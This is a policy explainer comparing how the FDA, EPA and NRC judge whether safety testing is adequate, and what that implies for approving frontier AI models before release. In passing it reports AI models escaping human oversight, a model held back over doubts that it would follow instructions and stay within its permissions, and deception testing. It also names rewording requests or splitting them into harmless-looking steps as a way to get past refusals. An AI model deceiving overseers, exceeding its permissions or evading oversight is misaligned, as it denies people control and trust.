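# How the FDA, EPA and NRC judge whether safety testing is enough, and what this implies for AI models

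## What it means for an agency to judge whether safety testing is enough

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell new drugs in the United States. In December 2016 it declined to approve solithromycin, an antibiotic for pneumonia, largely because only 920 patients had taken the drug at the proposed dose and duration, too few to show how often it seriously harms the liver. The agency suggested a further study of about 9,000 patients, according to the drug's developer, Cempra (2016).

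FDA also wanted two factories to fix problems that its inspectors had found. It did not ask for more evidence that the drug worked, and its safety objection was that Cempra knew too little about the drug's risks. This was an adequacy review, an official judgment of whether the tests a company submits are good enough to support a conclusion about safety. FDA carries out these reviews for drugs, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for pesticides and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for nuclear reactors. Since 2023, some researchers, politicians and AI executives have proposed something similar for the most capable AI models, whose developers do most of the testing themselves.

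The figure of 9,000 patients is based on a drug that causes serious liver injury in one patient in 3,000. The chance that none of *n* patients is injured is (1 − 1/3,000)^*n*, or about 5 percent for 9,000 patients. If no cases appear among 9,000 patients, FDA can therefore rule out a rate of 1 in 3,000 or higher with 95 percent confidence. If none appear among 920 patients, it can rule out only rates above roughly 1 in 300. A drug that injured one patient in 1,000 would have about a 40 percent chance of causing no injuries in a 920-patient study.

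Whether a drug has been tested enough is a separate question from whether its benefits outweigh its risks. HCPLive's *FDA Rejects Solithromycin for Bacterial Pneumonia* reported that FDA's outside advisers voted on both. They voted 13 to 0 that solithromycin was effective, 12 to 1 that its maker, Cempra, had not adequately characterized the liver risk, and 7 to 6 that the benefits outweighed the risks. At least six of the thirteen advisers therefore thought that the benefits outweighed the risks but that the liver risk had not been adequately characterized.

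### Complete, true and good enough

An official reviewing an application can ask whether it includes every required item, whether it is true, and whether the tests, if honestly reported, support the conclusion that the product is safe for its intended use. A clerk with a checklist can do most of the work of confirming that the application is complete. Checking that it is true takes inspectors, who compare the report with the laboratory's records. Judging whether the tests are good enough takes people who know the science well enough to say what a better test would have looked for.

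The FDA regulation *Refusal to approve an NDA*, in the eCFR (the government's online edition of federal rules), treats these questions as separate grounds for refusing a new drug application (NDA). The agency may refuse an application that lacks required data on how the body absorbs the drug, or that omits a study without explanation. It may refuse one that contains "an untrue statement of a material fact". It may also refuse because the tests were inadequate, the results do not show that the drug is safe, or there is too little information to decide. FDA does not have to prove that the drug is harmful.

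EPA also separates completeness from adequacy. *Approval of registration under FIFRA sec. 3(c)(5)* (2022) lets EPA grant a full approval under FIFRA, the federal pesticide statute, only if the application is complete and "no additional data are necessary" for the agency's decision.

A file can be complete and truthful and still fail, as an invented AI case shows. Suppose a developer must report whether its new model would help someone make a biological weapon. Its staff write 50 requests for help with growing a dangerous virus, put each one to the model once, in plain English, and record 50 refusals. The company reports these results and concludes that the model is safe to release. The report is complete because it includes the biology test the form required, and every number in it is correct.

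It is still a poor test. Even if the 50 requests were a fair sample of what people will ask, the arithmetic from the solithromycin case rules out only a failure rate above about 6 percent, and a person who wants the answer can ask hundreds of times. The staff also didn't reword the requests or split them into harmless-looking steps, as a determined person would. They never found out how much virology the model could provide if it did not refuse. An official with the power to ask only whether the report is complete and true would have to accept it.

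Misstatement liability, meaning legal penalties for false or misleading statements about testing, would probably not apply to this developer either. Calling its 50 requests exhaustive might count as misleading, but the developer could fix that with more modest wording, without improving the weak test.

The boundaries are not always clear. When FDA rejected midomafetamine (MDMA), which the company Lykos had studied as a psychiatric treatment, it objected that the trials had not recorded pleasant or neutral experiences that bear on the drug's potential for abuse. The studies therefore "failed to adequately characterize the safety" of the drug, FDA wrote in a letter quoted in Fierce Biotech's *'Several concerning observations'*. One could call this missing data or bad test design. Regulators can also do much of the judging in advance by writing a good checklist. The U.S. Code's *Registration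 of pesticides* requires EPA to publish guidelines on the kinds of information it needs, and if those guidelines are sound, a complete file is close to adequate. But writing them takes expertise, and EPA can still ask for more information.

Testing is adequate only for a particular use. Vanda Pharmaceuticals applied to sell tradipitant for nausea in gastroparesis, a chronic disorder in which the stomach empties too slowly. In its *Proposal to Refuse to Approve a New Drug Application for TRADIPITANT* (2025), FDA objected that the controlled trials had lasted only 12 weeks, while most patients would need the drug for months or years. Twelve weeks might be enough for a drug that people take for a few days. Safety was not the only problem, since Vanda's phase 3 trial had found no significant difference between the drug and a placebo on its main measure. *US FDA Denies Tradipitant Hearing* (Sutter,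 2026) reported that the agency had refused Vanda's request for a hearing.

An agency's review of whether testing is enough matters more when a decision depends on it. *An FDA for AI* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) uses "approval regulation" to mean that a regulator requires a company to test its product, then uses the results to decide whether the company may proceed, for instance by releasing it. Carpenter and Ezell argue that the testing rules and the veto strengthen each other. The agency can specify how companies run the tests because it needs particular results to make its decision, and companies test more than they otherwise would because the agency can refuse approval. They add that most of the cost comes from the experiments done before the decision.

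A government can also require tests or disclosure without having the power to veto a product. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI did this by requiring some developers to report test results to the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### The three agencies

FDA approves drugs under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which Congress passed after a liquid form of the drug sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approval regulation of AI, recounts that the maker had checked the product's flavor, appearance and fragrance but not its toxicity. The act's current text, in the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*, requires FDA to refuse a drug if the company's studies lack "adequate tests by all methods reasonably applicable" to show whether it is safe for the use on its label, or if FDA has "insufficient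 information to determine whether such drug is safe". Since 1962 companies have also had to show that a drug works, so FDA can weigh its benefit against its risk.

EPA licenses, or "registers", pesticides under the Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act (FIFRA). The applicant must show that the product "will not generally cause unreasonable adverse effects on the environment" (quoted in the Migrant Clinicians Network's *EPA Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act*). The U.S. Code's definition of the environment includes people. To decide whether a risk is unreasonable, EPA must weigh the economic, social and environmental costs and benefits of using the pesticide, so a product that does some harm can still qualify if its users benefit enough. Residues in food must meet a stricter standard, a "reasonable certainty" of no harm. EPA can also grant conditional approval,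 which lets a company sell a pesticide before submitting some of the required tests. EPA's *Choice of standards for review of applications* bases the choice between full and conditional criteria mainly on how far the agency has reviewed the existing data for "completeness and scientific validity".

The NRC licenses the construction and operation of civilian nuclear reactors under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. The statutory standard is "adequate protection to the health and safety of the public", and Congress left the commission to decide how much protection is adequate. The NRC's own rules require "reasonable assurance" that a company can run the plant without endangering the public. The NRC cannot run a trial on thousands of reactors, and the most serious accidents are ones it aims to prevent from ever happening. Its reviewers therefore judge engineering analysis and computer models alongside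 physical tests, and the applicant has to persuade them that the calculations describe the real plant.

| | FDA (drugs) | EPA (pesticides) | NRC (reactors) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required data | Laboratory, animal and human studies | Studies in EPA's guidelines, plus extras on request | Safety analysis and supporting tests |
| Burden of proof | Applicant; too little information means refusal | Applicant; some data may follow approval | Applicant; must show reasonable assurance |
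| Review clock | 180 days in statute; usual goal 10 months | Varies by type of application | 18 months at most, under a 2025 executive order |
| Funding | Company fees and taxes | Company fees and taxes | Mostly company fees |

The agencies have different review timelines and require different evidence, but all of them put the burden of proof on the applicant. A company that doesn't supply enough evidence doesn't get approval. By contrast, an AI developer in the United States may release a model unless someone has legal grounds to stop it.

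### AI models and who tests them

The AI proposals concern frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. One such model can write software, answer medical questions and draft a contract, so it has no single intended use of the kind a drug label states. Carpenter and Ezell add that these models are costly to develop, lend themselves to misuse and may pose risks to society as a whole. As newer models surpass it, a model can stop being a frontier model within a year without becoming any safer.

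A model evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or what people can make it do. To measure ability, testers might give the model laboratory problems in virology and score its answers. To measure tendency, they might put it to work in a simulated office and watch whether it deceives its supervisor. To learn what people can make it do, they try to get past its refusals. Developers publish the results with a new model in a system card, which also describes the model's safeguards.

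The developer's own staff run most of these tests. They also choose what to test, decide what score would be worrying and write the card. Outside bodies, called independent evaluators, also test models or review developers' risk assessments, but they largely depend on developers for access. They include the UK government's AI Security Institute, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and nonprofits such as METR. In 2024 *Certified Safe* described all pre-release testing by US developers as voluntary. California and the European Union have since put duties on large developers, but no US official has to agree that the tests were good enough before a frontier model goes on sale.

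People disagree about what to do about that gap. Supporters of approval before release want an agency to judge the tests and keep a frontier model off the market until the tests satisfy the agency. Opponents, including Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, quoted in the AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), reject such licensing and call proposals of this kind a "recipe for technological stagnation". Others would leave the judging to independent evaluators and give an agency only limited powers, such as setting standards for the evaluators and acting on their most serious findings.

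## The case for requiring approval before an AI model is released

Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research on neural networks underlies today's AI, called for an FDA-style approval process in October 2026, as Shibu reported in *He Helped Create Modern AI* (2026). Hinton told a podcast that a company must do about a billion dollars' worth of work to convince FDA before it can sell a new drug, and that AI companies should face at least that requirement (IT之家, *AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制*, 2026). According to Huxiu's longer account, *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), he had heard the idea at a closed briefing for US senators. He does not want to halt AI, and he compares regulation to a steering wheel rather than a brake.

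In May 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that he would create "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities". Later that year, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, published *Safe before sale* (2023), which recommended approval gates where developers would have to prove to a regulator that their models were safe. *Certified Safe* proposed two gates for the largest AI projects, one before large-scale training and one before deployment.

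The AI Now Institute, which reprinted Altman's testimony in 2024, took no position on whether the United States needs a new AI agency. But it called approval before sale "potentially the most powerful stage of regulatory intervention", because companies have the most reason to comply when they cannot sell until they do. In July 2024 it considered any such rule for AI "a distant prospect", but by December 2026 members of Congress had drafted several. Earlier proposals dealt largely with expected harms, whereas a September 2026 letter to senators from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and allied organizations (ARI, 2026) cited incidents that summer in which AI models had escaped human oversight.

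### Why a developer stops testing too early

The argument for a veto begins with who pays when a model does harm. Suppose a developer's tests leave a 10 percent chance that its new model is dangerous. Releasing it would earn the developer $2 billion and would be worth $6 billion to society, including that profit and the benefits to users. A dangerous model would do $100 billion of damage, but the developer would run out of money after losing $5 billion in compensation and business. These figures are invented, and only the gap between the developer's figures and society's matters.

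| | Developer | Society, including the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from release | $2 billion | $6 billion |
| Loss if the model is dangerous | $5 billion | $100 billion |
| Expected result of releasing now | +$1.5 billion | −$4 billion |
| Highest chance of danger at which release still pays | 40% | 6% |
| Value of a further test that would settle the question | $0.3 billion | $5.4 billion |

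The developer expects to gain $1.5 billion ($2 billion minus a tenth of $5 billion), so it releases the model. A regulator who counts everyone's gains and losses expects a net loss of $4 billion ($6 billion minus a tenth of $100 billion), and refuses. They reach opposite decisions even though they agree on what the same test results mean and neither has lied or been careless.

Suppose that one more test, costing $0.5 billion, would show for certain whether the model is dangerous. The test gives the developer a one-in-ten chance of avoiding a net loss of $3 billion. That is worth $0.3 billion, less than the test costs, so the developer doesn't run it. The test is worth far more to society, because nobody should release the model without it, and the model would probably pass.

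If the regulator has a veto, the developer earns nothing without the test and expects to earn $1.3 billion with it, so it runs the test. The veto reduces the developer's expected profit by $0.2 billion and changes society's expected result from a loss of $4 billion to a gain of $4.9 billion.

With these figures, the developer would pay for the test voluntarily only if the chance of danger were above about 17 percent, but the test would be worth its cost to society if the chance were above about half a percent. Below half a percent, compulsory testing would waste money, which is a reason to limit the approval requirement to the most capable models, as *Certified Safe* does.

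Developers sometimes hold models back without being required to. IT之家 reported that OpenAI had shelved its latest model after tests raised doubts about whether it would follow users' instructions and stay within its permissions. That decision is consistent with the developer's commercial interest, since customers won't pay for an assistant that ignores them and the developer bears much of the loss. It would bear far less of the loss if a stranger used its model to make a weapon.

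Liability is a possible alternative to a veto. If the developer in the example had to pay the full $100 billion, it would run the test even if no regulator required it. Supporters of approval have to show that liability would fall short, and they have two good reasons to think so. No company could pay for the worst catastrophes, and the AI Now Institute points out that it is hard to prove in court that an AI system caused a particular harm. It adds that fines are often "a budget line that deep-pocketed tech firms build into their financial planning".

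### What a veto adds

A veto also lets the regulator choose the kind of test, as Carpenter and Ezell argue. The developer that stopped at 50 virology requests had no reason to run a tougher test, but it would run one if it could not sell the model otherwise.

Two formal models of approval describe how companies respond to this power. In Carpenter and Ting's *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (2007), a company knows more about its product than the regulator does. The company can test further, apply for approval or give up, depending on what it expects the regulator to do. A company that doubts its product has reason to test it again, or drop it, before spending money on an application that will probably fail. The regulator's mistakes therefore depend partly on which companies choose to apply. If applying is cheap, the regulator learns little from the fact that a company has applied.

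In *Research and the Approval Process* (2019), Henry and Ottaviani model a company that pays for research a little at a time. The company profits from approval whether or not the product is good, and it stops the research once it has persuaded the regulator or concluded that it never will. A regulator that decides as the evidence arrives will approve as soon as the evidence slightly favors approval. If the regulator instead commits in advance to a stricter standard, the company does more research, unless the standard is so strict that the company gives up.

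Henry and Ottaviani's model also supports an argument against a veto. They found that when research is expensive enough, society does better by leaving the decision to the company. Testing an AI model costs little compared with a clinical trial involving thousands of patients, so this exception may seldom apply to AI, but it could if a delay of a few months caused large losses.

Supporters also value what the public and other companies learn from required tests. A company that publishes a careful study of its own product helps its rivals and may embarrass itself, so it has little reason to publish one or even pay for one. The AI Now Institute cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski's argument that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a motive to find out. Drug companies now give FDA large quantities of internal documents, which it reworks for the public.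 This benefit would be somewhat smaller for AI, because a government would not want to publish a detailed account of how a model can help someone make a weapon.

The AI Now Institute supports these arguments, but it thinks FDA's approach suits finished applications, such as a tool with a defined medical use, much better than the general-purpose models underneath them. For general-purpose models, it sees "potentially intractable challenges", especially in listing the possible harms in advance, and it suggests that financial regulation may be a better guide. Its case for approval is therefore weakest for frontier models, which are the ones Hinton and the bills in Congress address.

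### The bills in Congress

The bills differ in whether a developer needs permission to release a model or only has to take part in testing. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938), which the Republican senator Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025 with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would only require developers to take part in testing. According to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, the Department of Energy would test models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers would have to hand over whatever the department requested, including code, training data and the model itself. A developer that released a model without complying would face fines of at least $1 million a day.

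However, the bill makes release conditional on the developer taking part, and nothing in LegisLetter's summary requires the model to pass. A developer could hand over everything, do badly on the tests and still release the model. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), a favorable analysis, describes the bill as requiring disclosure before deployment, with licensing only something the department might recommend to Congress within 360 days. The analysis also expresses regret that the bill would not cover models during training or while a company uses them internally. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day Hawley introduced it, and LegisLetter lists no action since.

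The Ban Superintelligence Act (H.R. 10538), which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled in September 2026, would go much further. It would pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence wrote safety rules. Developers would then have to submit plans before building a model and get final approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Casar argued that letting companies make voluntary commitments based on their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry". He had earlier called cutting-edge AI "less regulated than the average food truck" in a statement from Sanders's office.

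This bill combines approval regulation with a ban. A drug company whose evidence falls short can run another trial, but no test result would win approval for a superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, defines superintelligence to include systems that match human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". Roll Call reported that the bill would also ban models with "precursor characteristics", such as the capacity to deceive humans or to help design biological weapons. Developers already test for both, so a thorough evaluation submitted for approval could become evidence that the model was illegal, which would give developers a reason to test less thoroughly.

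In *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Cappelletti (2026) wrote that the bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. After Democrats won the November elections, Wilkins (2026) reported in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* that the bill was gaining support, though it was unclear whether moderates would back it.

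A third effort came from the Senate leadership. In September 2026, the Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The bill would also legally require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophes. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that the negotiators considered letting the commerce secretary demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps.

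A power to block a release is weaker than a requirement to approve it. Under the Senate draft, as reported, a developer could release its model unless the government stepped in, and could challenge that intervention in federal court. If officials were slow, or unsure what the tests meant, the release would go ahead. A drug, by contrast, stays off the market until the FDA is satisfied. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that the senators had published no text when the talks stalled at the end of September, and that Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait until after the election.

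By early December, the closest match to FDA's system was a newer bill, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write that the bill would require approval before release, and they think it would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. Two House proposals, the SAFE AI Act and a revised FRONTIER Act, would let the Commerce Department block dangerous models. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it under the new Democratic majority.

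### Could an agency learn the job?

The main objection to requiring approval is that no agency yet knows how to judge whether a frontier model's tests are good enough. An agency that can't tell a strong evaluation from a weak one might approve dangerous models and lend them its authority, or reject safe ones. Supporters reply that the FDA also lacked expertise at first. It gained that expertise because companies had to bring it evidence, and in the process, according to the AI Now Institute, it "catalyzed and organized an entire field of expertise."

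Much of the history supports this. When Congress gave FDA power over new drugs in 1938, an application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the agency objected. In 1960, the agency still had only seven full-time and four part-time physicians reviewing drugs. In 1962, after the thalidomide disaster, Congress added a requirement that drugs work and told FDA to apply it to drugs already on sale as well. The agency didn't have the staff for that, so in 1966 it hired the National Academy of Sciences, whose panels of outside experts reviewed more than 3,000 products. FDA didn't issue a detailed rule on what counts as an "adequate and well-controlled" study until 1970, although the phrase had been in the law for eight years.

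But the FDA had experience to build on. Its chemists had been policing adulterated food and medicine since 1906, and it had its own pharmacologists before the 1938 act. Daniel Carpenter's history of the agency, *Reputation and Power* (2010), argues that FDA reviewers were already weighing whether drugs worked during the 1950s, so the 1962 law partly ratified existing practice. They could also borrow methods from outside the agency. British researchers had published a landmark randomized trial of the antibiotic streptomycin in 1948.

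For nuclear reactors, the expertise clearly came before licensing. The Atomic Energy Commission, which licensed reactors before the NRC existed, took over the government's reactors in 1947, seven years before Congress let private companies own any. Its staff knew the technology because their agency had been building it, whereas no US agency has built a frontier model.

The history therefore supports a narrower reply than advocates usually give. An agency can learn much of its job after it gets its powers, if it starts with some scientific staff and can hire outsiders for the rest. But the FDA took decades to learn, and Hinton guesses that the risks will become much worse in only a year or two. Most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect until 18 months after passage, according to Hashim and colleagues.

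The reply also leaves out a difference in the rules. In the FDA's early years, a drug could go on sale unless the agency objected in time, so the agency's inexperience mostly helped applicants. Under the MONITOR Act, a model would stay off the market until it was approved, so an inexperienced agency would hurt developers.

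## The case against requiring approval before release

Opponents of required approval think even an expert agency would do more harm than good. Many made their case in May 2026, after Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, said the administration might require advanced models to be "proven safe" before release, as drugs are. The president's chief of staff soon softened that statement, but free-market research groups still attacked the idea.

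Another prominent opponent is Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser whom OpenAI hired in June 2026, according to Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?*. He told the podcast 80,000 Hours that he worries about where AI is heading but thinks early regulation could lock in a bad arrangement.

### Delaying every use at once

Delaying a general-purpose model affects everyone who would have used it, a wider group than the patients harmed by a delayed drug. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an essay in the newsletter Out of Control, gives the examples of doctors who read scans and engineers who look for software flaws. It warns that one delayed model "could slow or stop progress across the entire economy". Developers would lose money too. Ball, quoted in Willison (2026), wrote that they recoup much of a model's training cost in its first few months on sale, before competitors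 catch up.

The essay contrasts the 10 to 15 years it takes to develop a drug with the 10 to 15 months that an AI model often lasts. The comparison overstates the problem, because the drug figure counts from discovery in the laboratory. FDA's usual goal for its own review is ten months, though even that would take up most of a model's life.

Supporters of approval can reply that users would still have the previous model, so a delay would deny them only the improvement. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British AI policy, argues that a country gains economically from AI mainly through wide adoption rather than through lower barriers to developing frontier models. For example, a month's delay to a new model would matter little to a hospital that has not yet adopted the previous one.

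Opponents also accept some delay. In *Kicking the Tires*, Ball and Frazier (2026) proposed that developers voluntarily give the government two or three weeks to test a model before release. A review with a similarly short, firm deadline would answer much of this argument.

Two related objections would apply even with a short deadline. Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, argues in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* that foreign developers would keep releasing models, including ones anyone can download, so American companies would bear the burden while determined criminals got similar capabilities elsewhere. A head start of a few months would still give defenders time to repair vulnerable software, but this would help less if foreign developers caught up.

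Helen Toner of Georgetown University raised the other objection in remarks that Encode, an AI policy group, reproduced. She said that many of the most worrying risks come from how companies use models internally. Barriers to release would leave those risks in place and make outside experts wait longer to examine the models. Her objection applies to any review that starts only at release, however well an agency runs it. Reviewing a model before the developer's own staff start using it would largely avoid this objection.

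### Who can afford to apply

If an application cost $20 million regardless of the company's size, it would add 1 percent to the cost of a $2 billion model and 50 percent to the cost of a $40 million one. Lyons (2026), who writes for the American Enterprise Institute, argues in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* that OpenAI and Anthropic could absorb such costs much more easily than startups could. He notes that established companies have often welcomed regulation because it protects them from competitors, though he does not doubt that Sam Altman was sincere about safety when he asked the Senate for licensing in 2023.

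Most proposals exempt small developers and less capable models. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, doubts that this would work for long. A threshold that covers only the leaders today will cover much smaller companies later, as everyone's models improve. Congress could let an agency update the threshold, but a threshold can also be based on the wrong measure. Ball points out that many thresholds written before "reasoning" models appeared would have missed those models, even though they were plainly at the frontier. Much of their ability came from extra training after the main training run.

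An approval requirement might also hurt the companies it exempts. The voluntary testing framework that the White House drew up in August 2026 apparently left out models that anyone can download. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reported that some in the industry feared customers would prefer "government-approved" models as a result. Any official seal would have some of this effect, even one from a voluntary program, whereas Congress can limit the cost of applying by choosing who must apply and charging small companies less.

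### Speech and political favoritism

US courts rarely let the government require permission before people publish something, which they call a prior restraint. Out of Control's essay argues that requiring approval for "speech-generating tools" would probably be an unconstitutional prior restraint. Castro considers AI models more like publications than drugs, and notes that laws against fraud and defamation apply after publication. He adds that even the narrow requirement that former national security officials submit their books for review has caused years of disputes.

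This argument assumes that courts will treat the release of a model as protected speech, which is uncertain. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), a study of the likely lawsuits, treats them as a reason to design a licensing system carefully rather than abandon it. But the necessary changes could be large. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court said that a state could license films only if the censor carried the burden of proof, acted quickly and got a prompt ruling from a court. Under those rules, an AI agency would have to show that a model was dangerous to block its release, whereas FDA can refuse a drug because too little is known about it.

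Opponents also fear favoritism. A developer that had spent billions on a model couldn't sell it until an official approved it. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that an administration could use this power to demand concessions, which might start as sensible safety conditions and end as limits on speech. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organization, wrote in July 2026 that an AI regulator would probably punish companies that politicians disliked.

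Congress has often tried to prevent this kind of abuse by making agencies independent of the president. Gadinis (2026) argues in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* that Congress can no longer do this. He writes that every federal agency except the Federal Reserve has answered to the White House since the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter* in June 2026.

Supporters of required approval reply that officials already punish AI companies without a licensing law. In June 2026, for example, government export controls led Anthropic to withdraw its new model, Fable. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* described an earlier improvised intervention as "what happens in the absence of actual regulation". In August, a federal judge ruled that one of the administration's sanctions on Anthropic was unconstitutional retaliation, but in September an appeals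 court upheld another sanction.

Some opponents make a similar point. Ball (2026), in *Leviathan Waking*, imagines a country with no drug regulator, where the government goes within weeks from leaving drug companies alone to banning a valuable drug indefinitely. Ball meant this to describe what had happened to Anthropic. The Cato Institute calls FDA-style approval "deeply flawed" but thinks the informal process is worse, because a law would at least make officials publish their reasons and let companies appeal. It wants Congress to pass a law limited to significant risks.

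Much of the favoritism argument is therefore an objection to vague standards and secret decisions. Gadinis's point applies even under a clear statute, because a president could still dismiss an official for approving a model from a disfavored company. Appeals would help, but if an appeal took a year, the model might be obsolete by the time the developer won.

### Which mistakes officials fear

When an agency approves a dangerous product, reporters can interview the victims and Congress can summon the official who signed the approval. But people who would have benefited from a safe product that the agency refused may never know it. Out of Control's essay calls these people an "invisible graveyard" and gives the example of beta blockers, heart drugs that reached American patients years after Europeans had them.

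Even a conscientious official may respond to this difference. In the invented example of the developer, release would bring society $6 billion in benefits but might cause $100 billion of damage, so it was worthwhile for society only if the chance of danger was below 6 percent. An official who counts all the damage but only a tenth of the benefits will refuse if the chance is above 0.6 percent.

The same official will also ask for too many tests. In the example, the further test was worth its cost to society only if the chance of danger was above about half a percent. But the official doesn't pay for the test and can point to it later if something goes wrong, so it looks worthwhile to the official however small that chance is.

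Henry Miller and David Henderson wrote of FDA in 2007 that a fearful regulator demands unnecessary tests "to provide himself with cover should anything go wrong". Ross Marchand quotes them in *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control* (Washington Examiner, 2026) and adds that FDA approved only 46 new drugs in 2025, about as many as ten years earlier, although companies were testing far more. The flat number of approvals is weak evidence of excessive caution, because many drugs that enter trials turn out not to work.

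AI could make the problem worse. Lyons argues that a drug's risks are limited and measurable, whereas people can use a language model in nearly infinite ways. So a nervous official could always think of another test. Carpenter and Ezell also list the deeper uncertainty about AI's risks among the reasons why approval regulation, "simplistically applied", would suit frontier AI badly.

However, the developer's incentives are biased toward release. The developer in the example would release its model as long as the chance of danger was no more than 40 percent. At 40 percent, society would expect to lose $34 billion, while refusing a safe model would cost at most $6 billion. But if the model were worth $60 billion to society, releasing it would be a net gain even at a 40 percent chance of danger, and the official's caution would cost more than the developer's bias. The argument therefore depends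 heavily on how large a new model's benefits are compared with the worst harm it could do.

The argument also depends on delay going unnoticed. AI developers are rich and can complain directly to the White House. Patients can draw attention to delay too, as when more than 1,000 people protested outside FDA's headquarters in 1988, during the AIDS crisis. Harm from an AI model may also be harder to trace than a drug's side effects, so an official would have less to fear from approving a model.

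Congress could reduce the bias by setting deadlines, requiring the agency to weigh benefits, and asking for reasonable assurance of safety instead of proof. Some bias would remain, because an official who approved a disastrous model would still have to answer for it. The argument therefore has some force against any veto, but much less against tests that only inform the developer's decision.

### What opponents would rely on instead

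Lyons would rely on lawsuits and on developers' own caution. When Anthropic found in its own testing that its Mythos model could find and exploit software flaws, it limited access to a small group of companies, though no law required it to. If other developers were less careful, Lyons argues, lawsuits would make them pay for the harm. The industry would also learn from each case which capabilities and uses cause injuries, and could gradually develop standards.

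Legal liability could work well for limited, traceable harms, such as those from bad medical advice. But it would come too late for a catastrophe, because courts learn from injuries that have already happened, and damages cannot undo an epidemic even if the developer could afford to pay them.

Insurers might watch developers more closely than courts do, but *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) notes that insurance policies typically exclude catastrophic risks. It recommends that a specialized insurer cover several major AI developers for those risks.

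Opponents also disagree about how much to rely on lawsuits. Ball would protect developers from liability when customers misuse their models, provided the developers accept oversight by private certifiers.

Castro wants Congress to give more money to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, so that it can work with developers to evaluate models. The government signed new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). In September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord that centers on independent audits and internal controls (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Londono welcomed the accord as a path toward self-regulation (*The Joint Commitment on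 Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, 2026).

Voluntary tests can be as rigorous as compulsory ones, but a developer can decline them or release its model despite bad results. Ball and Frazier suggest that developers would cooperate partly because a voluntary system is most likely to keep a mandatory one "off the table". Their plan therefore relies partly on the possibility of the regulation they oppose. Voluntary testing can become what the Cato Institute calls "a licensing system in disguise" if officials threaten regulation more openly.

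Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, prefers to apply existing laws to AI within each industry. For example, medical regulators would judge a system that reads scans, and bank regulators would judge one that approves loans. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, object that laws written for other industries are quick fixes whose problems accumulate, and they want a new expert agency.

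Existing law also leaves a gap when a model is used outside any particular industry, such as when it helps someone make a weapon. Ball agrees that policing how people use AI would not be enough, even under well-designed rules. But he favors voluntary checks of developers' safety practices by private bodies that the government authorizes and oversees.

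## The case for outside evaluators and limited agency powers

Some people want the law to make the largest developers open their frontier models to independent evaluators, but do not want an agency to approve each model. An agency could step in only on grounds listed in the law. Unlike Ball's plan, this approach would not let developers opt out.

One reason to stop short of requiring approval is that it might not work for AI yet. Carpenter and Ezell examine that doubt in detail but do not endorse a particular alternative.

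### What approval depends on

Under approval regulation, an agency requires tests and can veto a product. Carpenter and Ezell asked which conditions make this work for drugs and whether those conditions hold for frontier AI.

A regulator has to know what it is approving. A drug is a molecule, and patients' experiences with it are comparable enough that FDA can pool data from thousands of people. Companies can alter an AI model more easily, by training it further or connecting it to other software. Either change may affect what the model can do, and nobody has settled when the result becomes a new product. Someone could also steal an unreleased model and use it, which is less of a concern with a failed drug. That might justify requiring approval for large training runs as well as for release.

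The regulator also has to know which companies to watch. For now, the developers of the leading models are well known, and the rising cost of training may keep their number small, though cheaper methods could increase it. The company that offers a model to the public is often not the one that built it, and may lack the expertise or access to test the model properly.

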